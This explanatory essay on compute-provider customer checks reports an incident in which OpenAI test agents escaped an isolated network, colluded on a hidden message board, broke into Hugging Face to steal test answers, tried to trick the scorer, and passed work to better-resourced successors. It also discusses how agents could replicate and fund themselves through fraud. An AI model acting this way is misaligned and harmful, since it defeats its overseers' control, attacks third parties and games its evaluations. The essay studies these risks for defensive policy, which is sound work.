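OpenAI would pass any customer check, but in July 2026 an attack on another company began on its machines. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with their usual refusals reduced, on machines with no direct internet connection. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the only service they could reach, which supplied software packages, and then moved through the company's research network to a machine with internet access.

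The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test. They broke in using stolen login details and newly discovered flaws, and took the solutions from a database. They also got into four accounts at other services, and used one to relay traffic and another to store data.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work separately, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them found each other on a secret message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), reporting on the investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, writes that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheat, and the attack grew out of this effort.

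Light checks on identity and use would probably not have raised an alarm. A provider would have known the customer and seen an unremarkable amount of inference, and a signed proof would have confirmed that OpenAI was running one of its own models. OpenAI's security team noticed the strange activity. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion largely with its own AI.

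At 90 agents per server, 700 agents would fit on eight servers, or 64 GPUs. OpenAI's models may be larger than Yoneda's and its agents busier, but even ten times as many servers would be a tiny part of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI uses 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute. If agents misused 1% of OpenAI's share, the malicious share *m* would rise by 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, a large addition to the 0.28% in the earlier example.

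A secured provider could reduce this risk by asking customers who test dangerous models to let it monitor and limit outgoing connections from the machines they use. It could also agree with them in advance on how to shut everything down quickly. Both measures keep the customer's code and data private.

Agents may seek more compute simply because it helps them finish a task. Axios reports that the agent that created the message board handed its work to a successor with more resources when its own computing budget was running out. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes such behaviour to training that rewards models for solving problems by any means they can find. METR found that agents inside AI companies routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests.

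### How far self-replicating agents could get

An AI agent that escaped from its developer would need its own machines. To pay for them, it might turn to fraud. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) estimated that such agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for email fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier and ask for a payment. METR thought the agents could probably get past basic customer checks with shell companies, or buy gaming GPUs instead. It found no decisive barrier to the agents spreading widely, but was unsure how much this would add to the risk of a catastrophe.

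Each $100 million would rent about 4,200 H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour each. That is 0.02% of the world's AI compute, but it would run tens of thousands of agents. Agents that had to pay black-market prices would get fewer chips, and they would lose some each time a provider closed one of their accounts.

An agent could also copy itself onto machines it breaks into. Live in the Future describes a Palisade Research test in which an Anthropic model did this in 81% of attempts. The researchers made the task easier by telling the agents to replicate, leaving known flaws in the target machines and giving those machines suitable GPUs. In the real world, an agent would have to find poorly defended machines with enough memory and stay unnoticed on them. The GPU clouds that ran software two years out of date would be obvious targets, so security at ordinary providers matters here at least as much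 as identity checks.

### What the scheme would hinder most and least

The table matches each source with what it could supply if secured providers' checks worked as designed.

| Source | One model, run or fine-tuned | Thousands of agents | Large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or foreign providers | Yes | Yes, if several have chips free | At a few of them |
| Marketplaces | Yes | Yes, on scattered machines | Hardly |
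| Gaming GPUs | Yes, if the model is small | With hundreds of cards | No |
| Smuggled chips | Yes, but expensive | Yes | For states and large companies |
| Training over the internet | Unnecessary | Unsuitable | Well below the frontier |
| Stolen accounts | Yes | For hours or days | No |
| Front companies | Yes | Until somebody looks closely | Very hard |
| A trusted customer's own agents | Yes | Yes | Only if nobody notices for weeks |

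Controls on cloud compute would hinder large training runs most. These runs need many linked chips in one place for months, so there are few possible sellers and plenty of time to catch the customer. A malicious group that could not train its own model would have to wait until somebody published or leaked one that was good enough. The wait might be short, because open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier.

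The scheme would also make it harder, though not impossible, to run large numbers of agents. A group could divide 10,000 agents among a hundred sellers without losing speed, and no seller would see more than ten or so GPUs. But the group would need a hundred accounts, each of which could fail a check or lose access. In the earlier example, malicious users obtained 56,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 250,000 agents if a B200 counts as 2.5 H100s. Cutting that compute tenfold would leave enough for about 25,000 agents. That would be much better for potential victims, but it is still far more agents than attacked Hugging Face.

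The scheme would barely affect someone who runs a single open-weight model. A fraudster with a gaming GPU can run the model without applying to a cloud provider, and a fraudster without one can buy stolen access for $60 a month.

### Do refused customers go elsewhere?

No secured-compute scheme exists yet, so the best evidence comes from web hosting and banking. In November 2008, internet companies cut off McColo, an American hosting firm whose customers controlled much of the world's spam. Spam fell by roughly two-thirds almost overnight, but within about four months it returned to its old level because spammers had found other hosts.

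Collier, Thomas, Clayton and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, studied services that knock websites offline for a fee. When police closed a single service, the number of attacks fell only briefly. In December 2018 the FBI acted against many services at once. Attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks, and the market's structure changed for longer. Similarly, a scheme that covers most compute providers at the same time should do better than one that adds them slowly, because refused customers would have fewer other providers to turn to.

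Unchecked GPU clouds could attract malicious users in the same way that the least cooperative tax havens attracted bank deposits. From 2009, the G20 countries pressed tax havens to sign treaties to share information about bank customers. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) found that a treaty reduced the deposits that people from the partner country held in the haven by about 11%. Much of that money moved to havens that had no treaty with the owner's country instead of returning home.

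Supporters of customer checks can reply that a control has value even if some people get around it. A group that moves to a worse supplier pays more, loses time and has to trust people who may cheat it or talk to the police. Attacks fell by a third for ten weeks, which spared many victims, even though the attackers later returned. If refused customers had to pay double, renting eight H100s for a week would cost them $3,700 more, which a successful gang could afford. Training a model like GLM-5.3-Flash would cost an extra $7.3 million, which would put off far more people.

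Careless GPU clouds may also be harder to replace than careless web hosts. A spammer can use almost any cheap server, so a new host can open within days. A new GPU cloud needs thousands of scarce chips from Nvidia or a few other companies. These suppliers could refuse to sell to a provider that repeatedly ignores complaints. The provider could keep renting out the chips it already owned, but those chips would fall further behind the newest ones each year.
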